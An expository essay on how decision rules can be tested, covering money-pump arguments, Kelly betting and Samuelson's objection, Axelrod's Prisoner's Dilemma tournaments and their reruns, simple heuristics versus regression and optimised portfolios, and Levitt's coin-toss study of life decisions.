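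A choice can also be evidence about a state without affecting it, as in Newcomb's problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people in separate rooms each decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one refuses, that person gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Refusing therefore brings $1 more whatever the other person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses players who are psychological twins and know that they think alike. A follower of CDT still refuses, because neither twin's choice causes the other's. But if twins always choose alike, each gets $1 when they refuse and $3 when they cooperate. Refusing dominates when the other player's choice is held fixed, but this doesn't make "refuse" the better rule for both twins to have.

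### Money pumps

The money pump is a dominance argument against circular preferences, which can arise in ordinary situations. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

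Suppose she would pay more than $1 to satisfy each of these preferences, and she is holding a one-lump cup. A trader offers to swap it for a three-lump cup for $1. She accepts, pays another $1 to swap that for a two-lump cup, and pays a third dollar to get back to a one-lump cup. She is now $3 poorer with nothing to show for it, and the trader can repeat the cycle, taking another $3 each time.

The usual reply is that only someone who treats each offer as the last would fall for this. Suppose she knows that there will be three offers and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers one lump to two. This means that if she accepted the second offer, she would end up with one lump. She would refuse the second offer, because she would already be holding a three-lump cup, which she prefers to one lump.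 So she makes only the first trade, paying $1 for a cup she likes more than her original one. If the trader planned six offers, the same reasoning would lead her to refuse even the first, because she would foresee ending up with two lumps, which she likes less than the one she has.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that works even on people who reason this way, provided that the trader persists. In that kind of pump, however, the reasoning requires the victim to trust herself to choose rationally later even if she has already chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this requirement. Gustafsson's book uses a pump of the improved kind, in which the trader asks for the money at the start:

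| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 and keep the one-lump cup | One lump, $1 poorer, no more offers | She gets the next offer |
| Swap it for a two-lump cup, free | Two lumps, no more offers | She gets the next offer |
| Swap it for a three-lump cup, free | Three lumps | One lump, nothing paid |

She would accept the last offer, since she prefers three lumps to one. So the middle offer is effectively a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump for $1 and two lumps for nothing, so she pays. She could have kept her cup for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small gifts of money would not change her preferences, a longer version could cost her more than $1,000,000.

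One objection is that paying was sensible, because she had no way to stop herself from swapping the cup later. Gustafsson agrees that it was sensible given her preferences, but he thinks the preferences are at fault, because they are why she couldn't rely on herself to keep the cup. He also rejects the idea that she could avoid the loss by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan, as McClennen's resolute chooser would.

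Another objection is that paying for a cup she could have had free may be a different outcome from simply paying for a cup, and she might dislike it more. Gustafsson answers that if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, no series of choices will ever count as inconsistent. He treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. This restriction needs its own defence, because the regret-avoider in Verbeek's example cares about what she could have had, and the argument works against her only if caring about that is irrational.

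When the pump works, it leaves its victim worse off by a standard she accepts, since she has the same coffee and less money. The argument doesn't show which of her preferences she should give up. She could rank the three cups in six ways without ties, and all six would protect her equally well. If her goal is to eat less sugar, the order "three lumps, then two, then one" is consistent but serves that goal worst. The argument also doesn't show how often anyone meets such a trader, and whether inconsistency leaves real people worse off is an empirical question. Manski thinks the requirement for consistent rankings has a clear foundation only where dominance already orders the options.

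Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for three of the four axioms that together imply expected utility theory, and something close to a money-pump argument for the fourth. If he is right, every rational person chooses between gambles as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The axioms do not determine which function, so a bold gambler and a very cautious one can both satisfy them.

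### The long-run argument

Consider a bet on a fair coin that wins $3 or loses $2. Its expected value is 50 cents, but anyone who takes it once has an even chance of losing money. The chance of an overall loss falls quickly with repetition:

| Number of bets | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $2.50 | 50% |
| 10 | $5 | $7.91 | 17% |
| 100 | $50 | $25 | 1.8% |
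| 1,000 | $500 | $79 | Less than one in a billion |

The expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 1,000 bets, breaking even would require a result more than six standard deviations below the expected total. This follows the law of large numbers: the average result of many independent trials almost certainly comes close to its expected value. The bets don't have to be identical. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that maximizing expected utility will probably maximize total utility over a varied series of decisions, if the uncertain events are independent and neither the probabilities nor the utilities are too extreme.

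Over 1,000 such bets, the rule "accept any bet with a positive expected value" is almost certain to make more money than the rule "never bet". But this result applies to a long series of bets and gives no such assurance to someone who will be offered only one. The economist Paul Samuelson objected in *Risk and Uncertainty* that repetition also increases the largest possible loss. A hundred bets that could each lose $100 could together lose $10,000. The chance of losing that much may be tiny, but a person with barely enough to live on might refuse any series, however long, in which she could lose money. For the coin bets, the largest possible loss rises from $2 to $2,000.

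### When winnings compound

The argument also depends on gains adding up, but gains multiply when people reinvest them. The same textbook describes startups that each have a 20 per cent chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise lose it all. Suppose an investor receives a fresh £100,000 every year for ten years and puts it into a new startup each time. A single success pays £1,000,000, which is as much as she invests over the ten years, so she has an 89 per cent chance of at least breaking even. If she starts with £100,000 and reinvests everything each year, one failure leaves her with nothing to invest. All ten startups must succeed for her to have any money left, and the chance of that is about one in ten million.

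In a less extreme gamble, a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a bettor may stake any share of her money on heads at even odds, ten times in a row. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth grows by 20 per cent per toss and ends at 1.2¹⁰, or 6.19, times what she started with. No other staking rule has a higher expectation. But her chance of avoiding ruin is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. The whole average comes from the one case in 165 in which she wins every toss and ends with 1,024 times her original money.

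In 1956 John Kelly proposed a rule for such situations, which is to stake the share that gives wealth the highest long-run growth rate. Over many tosses, about 60 per cent multiply the bettor's wealth by 1 + f and the rest by 1 − f, where f is the share she stakes. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies again, this time to the growth rate per toss:

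g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. At even odds, the Kelly stake is always the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The table compares it with some other stakes, with starting wealth set at 1:

| Share staked each time | Expected wealth after ten tosses | Median wealth after ten tosses | Long-run growth per toss |
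|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | Ruin |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but median wealth peaks at a stake of 20 per cent. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, someone who staked 40 per cent of her money each time has about 9 per cent of her original money, while someone who staked 20 per cent has more than 500 million times hers. Over only ten tosses, the Kelly bettor, who stakes 20 per cent, still has a 37 per cent chance of ending up behind.

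The main proofs in favour of Kelly's rule concern what happens as the number of bets grows without limit. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) considers independent repetitions of a game in which some strategy almost surely makes the player's wealth grow without limit. It proves that, compared with any essentially different strategy, Kelly's rule gives a shorter expected time to reach a target sum once that sum is large enough. It also proves that if a player's strategy doesn't come close to Kelly's in the long run, a Kelly bettor will, with probability one, eventually be richer than she is by any given factor. Algoet and Cover's *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) extends such results to investments whose returns need not be independent or follow any particular pattern, for an investor who maximizes the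 expected logarithm of her return at each step, given what she then knows.

With a fixed number of tosses, the best rule can be quite different. Suppose the bettor needs to at least double her money in ten tosses of the 60 per cent coin and has no use for anything less. If she keeps to the Kelly stake, she needs at least eight heads, and her chance is 17 per cent. Breiman worked out the highest chance any strategy can give of reaching such a target, which here is 73 per cent.

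### Samuelson's objection

Some writers concluded from the long-run results that anyone investing for long enough should follow Kelly's rule. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, called this inference false. He accepted that the Kelly investor is "virtually certain" to end up richer over a long series of investments. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he again granted that someone who follows the rule will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But this doesn't make the rule best for someone who values wealth differently, however long the series is.

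Suppose the value of wealth x to the bettor is √x, so that she needs four times the money to be twice as well off. Each toss multiplies √x by either √(1 + f) or √(1 − f). Since the tosses are independent, her expected utility after n tosses is the average multiplier for one toss, raised to the power n. The stake that is best for one toss is therefore also best for a thousand, and for her it is 38 per cent. A longer series does not bring it any closer to 20 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the other power functions that Samuelson used as counterexamples:

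| Value of wealth x | Best stake with the 60% coin | Chance of heads for which this is the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 100% |
| √x | 38% | 69% |
| ln x | 20% | 60% |
| −1/x | 10% | 55% |

A rule that almost certainly leaves someone poorer can still have the higher expected utility. Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2025) explain why in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. The probability of an unusual share of heads shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer, but wealth in those cases also grows or shrinks exponentially, so they can still dominate the average. They show that a long-term investor with a utility function of this kind should act like a Kelly investor who has the wrong odds. The last column of the table gives those odds for the coin. Neither bettor is mistaken about the coin, but the one who values √x stakes as though heads came up 69 per cent of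 the time, because very good runs matter so much to her, and the one who values −1/x stakes as though it were 55 per cent, because very bad runs matter so much to her. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should give unlikely events so much influence.

Defenders of Kelly's rule have largely accepted the mathematical objections to it. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, agrees that the objections are theoretically correct but considers the rule extremely valuable in practice. He illustrates its risks with a simulation of 700 favourable bets, repeated 1,000 times. Starting from $1,000, Kelly's rule produced a median of $17,269 and a worst result of $18. Staking half as much produced a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145. He also quotes Harry Markowitz, who thinks it reasonable to say that one portfolio does better than another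 "in the long run" if, with probability one, it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead forever. Markowitz adds that this doesn't mean an investor with a finite life should choose that portfolio.

Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, defends the logarithm on other grounds, arguing that it represents the rate at which a person's wealth grows over time, not a taste for money. He also complains that free choice of a utility function can be used to justify reckless behaviour. A person who stakes everything ten times because she values wealth in exact proportion to its amount does seem reckless. But calling her reckless criticises what she wants, and Kelly's theorems give no reason to want something else. Even people who agree on growth as the goal may measure it differently. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average growth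 rate by its standard deviation, and by this measure the best choice for the same 60 per cent coin is not to bet at all.

Breiman wrote that how much to bet "depends, of course, on what our goal utility is". Proofs about Kelly's rule compare ways of betting by a goal that has already been chosen. The 20 per cent stake is best for long-run growth, but someone who cares more about avoiding very bad runs can accept all the theorems and still stake 10 per cent.

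## What tournaments and simulations can establish

Proofs like Breiman's apply to a coin with known odds, which does not react to the bettor. When a rule is tested against dozens of other people's rules, or on real stock market records, there may be nothing useful to prove. A researcher can still run the rule and its alternatives on a computer under the same conditions and compare their scores.

Anyone designing such a test has to choose the competing rules, the environments, the score and the data to hold back, and a bad choice of any of these can produce the wrong winner. A researcher who spends far more time adjusting her own rule than its rivals will probably find that hers wins. She can also get the result she wants by choosing the environments, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no search method has an advantage in all of them. A score that counts victories may favour different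 rules from one that adds up gains.

If a rule has settings that can be adjusted to fit past cases, the tester should adjust them on one set of cases, the training data, and score the rule on others that she has held back. Otherwise a rule can score well without being able to predict new cases. A table of last year's weather matches last year perfectly but is little use for predicting this year's. If the cases are daily temperatures, the tester should hold back a later period rather than every tenth day, because a day's temperature is easy to guess from the days on either side. And if she tries fifty versions of a rule on the held-back cases and reports the best score, that score tends to overstate how well the version will do on new cases, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

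### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts on game theory to submit computer programs for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent, and he reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). On each move, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they both defected, meaning they refused to cooperate. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Each of the 14 entries played matches of 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two players who always cooperated would get 600 points each per match, and two who always defected would get 200 each.

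TIT FOR TAT, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match, and the runner-up averaged 500. TIT FOR TAT never outscored its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It won on total points because it got most opponents to cooperate.

TIT FOR TAT also won Axelrod's second tournament, which he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants had read his analysis of the first tournament. Matches now varied in length, averaging 151 moves, so that nobody could safely defect on a known last move.

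The results of the first tournament were a poor guide to the second in other ways. A more forgiving program, TIT FOR TWO TATS, defects only after two defections in a row, and it would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came twenty-fourth. Some of its new opponents defected occasionally to test whether the other program would retaliate. One of them never defected twice in a row, so TIT FOR TWO TATS never retaliated against it.

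Axelrod checked whether TIT FOR TAT's second win depended on the mix of entries. He gave extra weight to different kinds of opponent in six hypothetical tournaments, and TIT FOR TAT won five and came second in the other. He also simulated a long series of tournaments in which each program became more or less common according to its score in the previous one. HARRINGTON, a program that exploited weaker ones, spread for about 200 generations. Then the programs it exploited became rare, and by the thousandth generation HARRINGTON had died out and TIT FOR TAT was the most common program. These checks are useful, but they only reweighted programs that people had already submitted.

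### How the opponents determine the winner

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score for every pairing in the first tournament, so anyone can recalculate the result with an entry removed. The entry that matters most to the result is DOWNING, which estimated how its opponent responded to its moves and chose accordingly. Its initial estimates treated opponents as unresponsive, so it started by defecting. It began cooperating in response to TIT FOR TAT's moves, but most other programs that were never the first to defect scored poorly against it.

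| Program | Points against DOWNING | Average, full tournament | Average without DOWNING |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT | 597 | 504 | 498 |
| TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI | 601 | 500 | 493 |
| NYDEGGER | 158 | 486 | 509 |

Without DOWNING, the third-placed program would have won.

Rapoport and colleagues changed the format of Axelrod's tournament by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and putting the group winners in a final, using the original match scores. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, TIT FOR TAT won 11 per cent of the finals and TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI won 30 per cent. They also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had beaten, which put TIT FOR TAT last. The change of format is the better criticism because it still measures programs by points, the goal Axelrod had set the entrants, and only gives more weight to matches between strong programs, whereas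 counting victories replaces that goal.

Luck also played a part, because some programs chose moves at random and each pair played only five matches. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for the second tournament's entries working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. TIT FOR TAT won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won about 31 per cent. The original runner-up fell to twelfth place. Its code contained a bug, which Knight and colleagues corrected, though they don't know whether the bug affected the original result.

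Knight and colleagues then added newer programs from a public library of 209 to the original entries. When they added one, TIT FOR TAT came first 85 per cent of the time. When they added four, it came first 75 per cent of the time. But when they added all 209, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place. Computers had trained 11 of the 15 programs above it by trying many versions and keeping those that scored well. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original tournament was especially favourable to TIT FOR TAT. Many of its entrants had designed their programs to work well with the previous winner, and on average the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves.

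TIT FOR TAT is also vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose two TIT FOR TAT players are cooperating and one defects by accident. On the next move, the other copies the defection while the first returns to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each gets 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting for 1 point each. In a long enough match, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four combinations of moves, however rare the mistakes are, and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random in the original tournament, Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of TIT FOR TAT.

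Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied both the opponents and the conditions. They drew between 3 and 195 programs at random from the same library, set the match length at random and ran four kinds of tournament: standard, with random mistakes, with a fixed chance of ending after each move, and with both. They repeated this about 11,400 times, for some 45,600 tournaments in total. To compare tournaments of different sizes, they rescaled each program's rank so that 0 means first and 1 means last, and took the median. The table includes tournaments with mistakes or uncertain endings only if the chance of each was at most 10 per cent.

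| Tournament | Best program | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 |
| Mistakes | DBS | 0 |
| Uncertain ending | Evolved FSM 16 | 0 |
| Both | Raider | 0.022 |

No program did well in every kind of tournament. In an earlier version of the work, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), TIT FOR TAT had a median rank of 0.34 in standard tournaments, well behind the leaders. Winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average program in their tournament, so how much a program should cooperate depends on its opponents.

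The 2020 version also shows how much the range of conditions affects the rankings. It allowed any chance of a mistake from 0 to 100 per cent, and at 100 per cent every program does the opposite of what its designer intended. A program called Grumpy ranked first over that range, while DBS, which its designers built to cope with mistakes, ranked outside the top fifteen.

Ten of the top fifteen programs in standard tournaments had learned by playing against programs from the same library that supplied the tournaments' opponents. This gave them an advantage that a test against new opponents would have removed, and Glynatsi and colleagues expected them to do well for that reason. The tournaments mixed the opponents in new combinations, but they do not show how the trained programs would do against opponents unlike any in the library. The same limitation applies to *Reinforcement learning produces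 dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017), which ran a tournament of 176 programs 50,000 times without TIT FOR TAT ever winning.

Entrants can also manipulate the mix of programs in a tournament. Glynatsi and Knight recount that a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries to an anniversary tournament in 2004. The team designed its programs to recognize one another and give up points to raise a teammate's score, and three of them took the top places. A copy of a winning program would have done worse in a tournament without those helpers.

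### "Take the best" and regression

Other tests use real-world data instead of opponents. Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran one such contest for the book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999). The task was to use several yes-or-no clues to judge which of two things scores higher on some quantity, such as which of two schools has more dropouts. The contest covered 20 environments, and Collins's *Model complexity* gives school dropout rates and fish fertility as examples.

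The "take the best" rule ranks the clues by how often each is right when it distinguishes between the two options. It checks the most reliable clue first. If that clue favours one option, the rule chooses that option and ignores the other clues. If not, it goes on to the next clue, and it guesses if none of them helps. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, uses every clue and calculates the weights that best fit the training data. A third method gives every clue equal weight and counts how many favour each option.

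Czerlinski and her colleagues measured how often each method chose correctly, first on the data used to set it up and then on data they had held back.

| Method | Clues used, on average | Correct on training data | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

A researcher who looked only at the training data would have chosen regression, but it did worse than both simpler methods on new cases. The differences are small, though, and the contest suited the simple rules because its designers had turned numerical clues into yes-or-no ones, which discards information that regression can use.

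### How a simpler rule can predict better

It may seem impossible for a rule that ignores information to predict better than one that uses it. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, describe the traditional view that such rules save effort at the cost of accuracy. The explanation for the exceptions is that a prediction can go wrong in two ways that a change of rule can affect. Bias is the gap between the truth and what the rule would predict on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. For squared errors,

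expected error on new cases = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the variation that no rule could predict.

Suppose one library branch lends an average of 52 books a day and another lends 48, with a daily standard deviation of 10 at each. A librarian who doesn't know these averages has five days of records from each branch and wants to predict lending on future days. She could use each branch's own five-day average, or average all ten days and predict the same number for both.

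The separate averages have no bias, but each uses only five days of data, so their variance is 10²/5 = 20. The combined average is off by 2 books at each branch in the long run, so its squared bias is 4, but it uses ten days, which lowers its variance to 10²/10 = 10. The noise is 10² = 100 for both methods.

| Days of records per branch | Method | Error on the records | Bias² | Variance | Error on new days |
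|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Separate averages | 80 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| 5 | Combined average | 94 | 4 | 10 | 114 |
| 50 | Separate averages | 98 | 0 | 2 | 102 |
| 50 | Combined average | 103 | 4 | 1 | 105 |

Separate averages always fit the existing records better because they adjust to each branch's lucky and unlucky days as well as to the real difference between the branches. With five days of records, that adjustment makes predictions for new days less accurate overall. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, and from thirteen days onwards separate averages predict better.

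*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) explains the success of take the best in these terms. Regression has to estimate how the clues relate to one another as well as to the answer, and with few cases those estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Take the best ignores how the clues relate to one another. The contest counted correct choices rather than squared errors, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the trade-off is similar.

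Ignoring the relationships between clues need not cause much bias. With three yes-or-no clues, take-the-best makes the same choices as a method that gives them weights of 4, 2 and 1, because the later clues together can never outweigh an earlier one. If the clues' real importance falls off that steeply, take-the-best loses almost no accuracy. If the clues are about equally important, it will often choose wrongly when the first clue points one way and the other two point the other way, and more data would not correct those mistakes.

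### Equal shares and optimised portfolios

Investors face the same problem when they divide their money. Harry Markowitz showed how to get the lowest risk for a given average return, if the investor knows each asset's average return and variance and how closely each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, that means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 pairwise figures. An investor who follows the 1/N rule puts an equal share in each asset and needs none of these figures.

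In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 1/N, which splits money equally among N assets, with 14 optimising models on seven sets of real returns. They fitted each model to past data and scored it on later returns. No model consistently beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return) or on the other measures. DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that errors in the models' estimates more than cancelled the gains from optimising.

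The errors are large because returns vary so much. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of 5/√120, or 0.46 points a month. That is about 5.5 points a year, which can easily exceed the real difference between two assets. An optimised portfolio then puts too much money into whichever assets happened to do well.

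Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets. In Gigerenzer's popular version of this result, investors must wait about 500 years. Collins quotes Gigerenzer's version in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and says that the academic story "gets messier".

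DeMiguel and colleagues tested the models on portfolios of stocks instead of individual stocks, which they acknowledged helps 1/N. Each portfolio is already diversified, so an investor loses less by dividing money equally among them. In a reply, Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) argued that the results depend on how much the assets differ in average return and variance. If the assets hardly differ, equal shares are close to optimal.

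Kirby and Ostdiek also objected that the original tests had used optimised portfolios with unusually large estimation errors and very frequent trading. In their own tests, optimising often did better than 1/N, though trading costs could cancel the gain. They designed simpler methods that traded less, and these stayed ahead even when costs were high. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) makes a similar case for methods that use each asset's variance but ignore how pairs of assets move together. Such methods require far fewer estimates than Markowitz's but still use some information that 1/N discards. So DeMiguel and colleagues' finding holds for the models and data they tested, but it doesn't show that equal shares are generally best.

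### From the simulation to the world

Running a simulation many times reduces the effect of luck but does not add new environments. The 25,000 reruns of Axelrod's tournament show very precisely how TIT FOR TAT does against the programs people submitted in 1979 and 1980, but even a million reruns would not show how it does against other programs. Likewise, the contest between take the best and regression compared many pairs, but they came from only 20 environments. In a paper on selection bias in tests of 1/N, Li proposes comparing investment rules across many datasets, because a result from a few may reflect the researcher's choice of datasets.

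Even a large random sample represents only the collection it came from. Glynatsi and colleagues drew their opponents at random from a library of programs that researchers and enthusiasts had written. Nobody chose those programs to match how often real people cooperate, retaliate or forgive. A tournament can establish that one rule does better than another against such opponents. To extend the claim to business partners or neighbours, one has to argue that they resemble those opponents in the ways that affect the ranking.

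Simulations show that the programs' ranking depends on how often partners misread each other and how long the relationship is expected to last. When Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of a match ending after each move take any value up to 100 per cent, a program that always defects had the second-best median rank. When they kept that chance below 10 per cent, defecting programs no longer dominated the top places. A shopkeeper with regular customers therefore has more reason to follow Axelrod's advice than an airport taxi driver, who rarely meets the same passenger twice.

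A result may depend on a condition that the test never varied. *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* also reports an experiment on choosing shares by whether people recognized the company's name. Collins notes in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics* that most of the portfolios beat the market, but that the experiment took place only once, while share prices were rising. Well-known companies might do better than others in a rising market and worse in a falling one, and returns from a single period cannot rule this out.

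## What evidence from people can establish

Unlike a computer program in a tournament, which follows its rule exactly, people forget or break rules, and those who adopt a rule usually differ from those who don't. A researcher testing whether a rule serves people's goals therefore has to separate the rule's effects from the effects of being the kind of person who uses it.

### What an ideal trial would randomise

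An ideal trial of two rules would recruit people who face the relevant problems and randomly assign each person to one of the rules. Both groups would get equally good instruction, since a worse rule might otherwise do better because it was taught better. The researchers would follow the participants through many decisions. Someone who didn't know which rule each participant had been assigned would measure how far that participant had achieved a goal fixed in advance. If participants can influence one another, as readers at the same library branch can, the researchers should randomly assign whole branches rather than individuals.

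Without random assignment, a useless rule can look useful. Suppose that 500 high earners each save £300 a month and 500 low earners each save £100, whatever rule they follow. The rule "save on payday and spend what is left" is followed by 80 per cent of the high earners and 20 per cent of the low earners. Its followers save an average of (400 × £300 + 100 × £100)/500 = £260 a month, and everyone else averages £140, so the rule seems to add £120 a month. If people had been assigned to follow the rule or not by coin toss, each group would have contained about 250 high earners and 250 low earners, and both would have averaged about £200.

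A researcher could instead compare high earners only with other high earners. That would account for income, but not for differences she hasn't measured. For example, she may not have measured patience, and patient people may both save more and like rules about saving.

If some participants ignore the rule they were assigned, those who follow it may be more patient than those who don't. Comparing only the followers could again confuse the effect of patience with the effect of the rule, so the researcher should first compare everyone assigned to one rule with everyone assigned to the other. This measures the effect of telling people to use the rule, which is often smaller than the effect would be if they all used it.

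### Levitt's coin toss

Few people would let a researcher decide whether they leave their spouse. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports the results of a study that came closer than most to making such decisions for people, by offering to toss a coin for those who could not make up their minds.

In January 2013 Levitt opened a website for people who were struggling with a decision. He publicised it through the podcast and blog of *Freakonomics*, the economics book he co-wrote, and on Reddit and in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. About 165,000 people visited over the following year and produced 22,511 usable coin tosses. Visitors chose a question from a menu, such as "Should I quit my job?", or wrote their own. They rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and then tossed a simulated coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails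 meant not making it for at least that long. About 30 per cent also named a friend or relative whom Levitt could question later.

Participants were free to ignore the coin toss, but it influenced their decisions. Two months later, about 63 per cent of those who answered the follow-up survey had made the choice that matched the toss, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had ignored it. Levitt had asked outside raters how important each kind of decision was. For the ten most important, which included ending a relationship, moving and having a child, the figure was 56 per cent.

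Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change were about one point happier than people who had not. The article describes the happiness scale as seven-point in some places and ten-point in others, but the average answer of about 7 makes sense only on a ten-point scale. This comparison has the same weakness as the savings example. Those who made changes were younger, had lower incomes and were less likely to be married, and they probably also differed in ways Levitt hadn't measured.

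The coin offers a way round this, because chance alone decided who got heads. Imagine 100 people who get heads on an important question and 100 who get tails. According to Levitt's six-month estimates, about 11 more people in the first group make the change, and the first group is about 0.24 points happier on average. If the coin affects happiness only by getting people to change, those 11 people account for the whole difference:

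effect of changing = 0.241 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points.

| Important decisions | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 4,607 | 2,874 |
| Increase in the share who changed, heads over tails | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
| How much happier those who changed were | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Estimated effect of changing on happiness | 0.55 | 2.15 |
| 95 per cent interval for that effect | −0.4 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 3.4 |

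For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, the estimated effect at six months was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. If people had been weighing their options well, those who were undecided should have ended up equally happy whichever option they chose. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions, though he calls his results "merely suggestive".

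### Choosing change when undecided

In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt offered the rule of thumb that whenever you can't decide, you should choose the option that represents a change. The rule is not in his article, and the experiment only partly supports it.

The estimate of 2.15 points applies to the people whose behaviour the coin altered, about one in nine of those with important decisions. The others would have done the same whichever way it landed. Some of them got heads but made no change, perhaps for good reasons. Under Levitt's rule they should change too, but the experiment can't show how they would have fared if they had.

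The calculation also magnifies small errors. Suppose that being told to change made people happier by a tenth of a point, whether or not they changed. Dividing by 0.112 turns that tenth into 0.9 points, so the real effect of changing would be about 1.3 points instead of 2.15. Estimates for single questions are even less reliable. The estimated effect of quitting a job is 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe. The two-month estimate for moving house is 56 points, with a standard error of 451, because the coin had almost no influence on whether people moved. At six months, the estimates for having a child and for trying to quit smoking are slightly negative and very uncertain.

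Dropout is another concern. People tossed coins over important questions 8,026 times, but the six-month analysis includes only 2,874 of those tosses, partly because Levitt ended the study before everyone's second survey was due. He used the reports from friends and relatives to find out who had failed to reply. At six months, 75 per cent of those who had followed the coin answered the survey, compared with 68 per cent of those who had not. Levitt calculates that such a difference in response rates could account for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions.

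The happiness estimate would be distorted more if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt found signs of this for less important decisions but none for important ones. But the six-month check covered only 478 people and had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

Friends' ratings suggest that people did not exaggerate their happiness to justify a difficult change. Like the people themselves, the friends reported that those who had changed were happier than those who had not, and by about as much. Levitt could not use these ratings to check the 2.15-point estimate, because there were so few that the standard error was nearly three points. Happiness is also only a proxy for whether people achieve their goals. Someone who stays in a dull job for her children's sake may be less happy and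 still have got what she wanted.

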